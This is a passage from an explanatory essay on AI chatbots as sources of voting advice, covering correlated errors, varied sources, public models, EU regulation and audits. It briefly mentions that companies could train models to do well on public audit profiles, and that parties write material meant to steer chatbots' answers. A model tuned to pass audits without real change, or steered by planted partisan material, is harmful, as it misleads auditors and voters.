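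A second chatbot also seems to help least when voters need it most. In the BBC's Welsh test, which Summer describes, the chatbots split over Lauren, the floating voter. Comparing them would have usefully shown her that the advice was unreliable, but not how to vote. For a factual question, a different kind of source, such as the official guide or a local reporter, is probably a better check than another chatbot.

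### More varied sources and models

If chatbots give similar advice because they draw on the same material, giving them more sources might make their advice more varied. Hall suggests that publishers license their articles to AI companies or supply them as structured feeds, instead of blocking crawlers and leaving chatbots to rely on party websites. The Japanese tests without web search suggest that this would solve at most part of the problem. Publishers also have good reason to hold out for payment, and small local papers, whose reporting matters most for obscure contests, have the least bargaining power.

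Labeling party material more clearly is an easier step. A party could mark its website as party material in a form that software can read, and an assistant could pass the label on to the voter. But someone has to decide what counts as party material, which is hard with a party paper like *Akahata* that also publishes news. Many supposedly independent outlets also have a party line, and outlets that hide their political backing won't label themselves.

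Hall also proposes that election commissions or nonpartisan groups publish every party's positions in one machine-readable format, so that chatbots can find a small party's positions as easily as those of a party with a daily newspaper. This should reduce tilt, but it would also make the assistants more alike, because they would all use the same file. It also might not stop parties from trying to manipulate chatbots' answers. Hall expects parties to write more and more material for chatbots instead of people. Campaigns and influence operations already do this, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of NPR's reporting.

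Publicly funded models would add sources of voting advice that no company controls. Swiss public universities released one such model, Apertus, in 2025. Erikson warns that Washington could influence foreign elections through orders to American AI companies, which gives other countries another reason to want public models. But a government would then be paying for advice on whether to keep it in office. Legal independence like that of some public broadcasters might help, although governments have put pressure on those broadcasters too.

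A public model would also need to make different mistakes, and a different owner doesn't guarantee that. In the earlier example, two equally popular assistants are each right 80 percent of the time, and the electorate chooses wrongly only if both are wrong. With a correlation of 0.39 between their errors, that happens on about 10 percent of questions. If a public model that is right only 65 percent of the time replaced one of them, its users would get worse advice. But the electorate would choose wrongly on only 7 percent of questions if the two models' errors were unrelated, and on 14 percent if the correlation were still 0.39. The public model helps the electorate only if the correlation is below about 0.17, and researchers have found little sign that separately built models differ that much.

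When several options fit a voter equally well, companies could add some variety with almost no downside. The assistant could name all of them or vary their order between users, as California varies the order of names on its ballots. No voter would be worse off, and no party would benefit from every tie. This would not fix factual errors, because varying factual answers just for the sake of variety would only give more people a wrong one.

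### Regulation and outside audits

Public authorities have so far relied mostly on warnings. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the data protection authority tested chatbots and told voters not to use them for voting advice, and the press covered the test widely. A warning costs little to issue and leaves people free to ignore it. But it may not reach those who most need it, because people who ask a chatbot how to vote may not follow the news closely.

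The EU's AI Act already requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, including risks to democratic processes. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to do the same for risks to elections and public debate, and to undergo independent audits. Simon argues that neither law fits chatbots well, because they find information as a search engine does but then write a personal answer. She wants regulators to close this gap and treat assistants that can influence votes as "democratic-impact systems". She also thinks companies shouldn't offer personalized voting advice until it is accurate, consistent and transparent.

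Strict conditions could amount to a ban in practice. According to Erikson, when the EU tried to inform voters by requiring online political ads to disclose how they were targeted, major platforms stopped running political ads there. An AI company that faced heavy penalties for poor voting advice and earned almost nothing from giving it would probably make its assistant refuse to give any.

Erikson's own proposal is lighter. Companies would have to adopt policies on voting advice, and independent auditors would check both the policies and the advice. A public agency could oversee the audits, universities or civil society groups could carry them out, or companies could hire auditors themselves. Few voters would read the reports, but journalists would, and companies would want to avoid embarrassing headlines. Auditors hired by the companies would have a reason to be lenient, though, because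 the companies would pay them and could replace them.

A single audit also goes out of date quickly. Companies change their models and instructions without notice, and findings about one election are weak evidence about the next. A standing audit would therefore have to repeat its tests before every major vote. This needn't be expensive, since putting a few hundred voter profiles to each assistant twice would be enough. If the profiles were public, however, companies could train their models to do well on them and change little else.

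The auditors would also need a benchmark, and no benchmark is neutral. If they used opinion polls, they would penalize an assistant for helping people find parties that suit them better. If they used a matching formula, the result would depend on which issues somebody chose and how they weighted them. Publishing results against several benchmarks would at least show how much the verdict depends on the benchmark.

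The choice becomes more dangerous when a government makes it. Fortune (2025) reports that an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025 bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" and names diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as a threat to reliable AI. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, had publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. The order covers only what the government buys, but companies that want federal contracts have a reason to adjust the models that voters use as well. A president is also a party politician and has a stake in how assistants describe the opposition. If every company tuned its assistant to one administration's idea of neutrality, the assistants would become more alike and could all shift together after the next election.

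Letting groups with different politics examine the same assistant would spread that power more widely. Anthropic has begun such a review with a free speech institute at Vanderbilt University, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Collective Intelligence Project. It covers political conversations, among other things. But Anthropic chose the reviewers and can decide which of their criticisms to act on.

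Election rules can also limit the harm from bad advice. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, had language models vote in place of real people, including in a scheme that let residents of the Swiss town of Aarau choose which local projects to fund. The models were poor at guessing what each resident wanted. But proportional methods, which give every group of voters a share of the budget, produced results much closer to the residents' real choices than a method that funded the most popular projects first. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o mini, and they replaced voters instead of advising them. Proportional methods also don't apply to a yes-or-no ballot measure, where shared advice probably matters most, because only one side can win.
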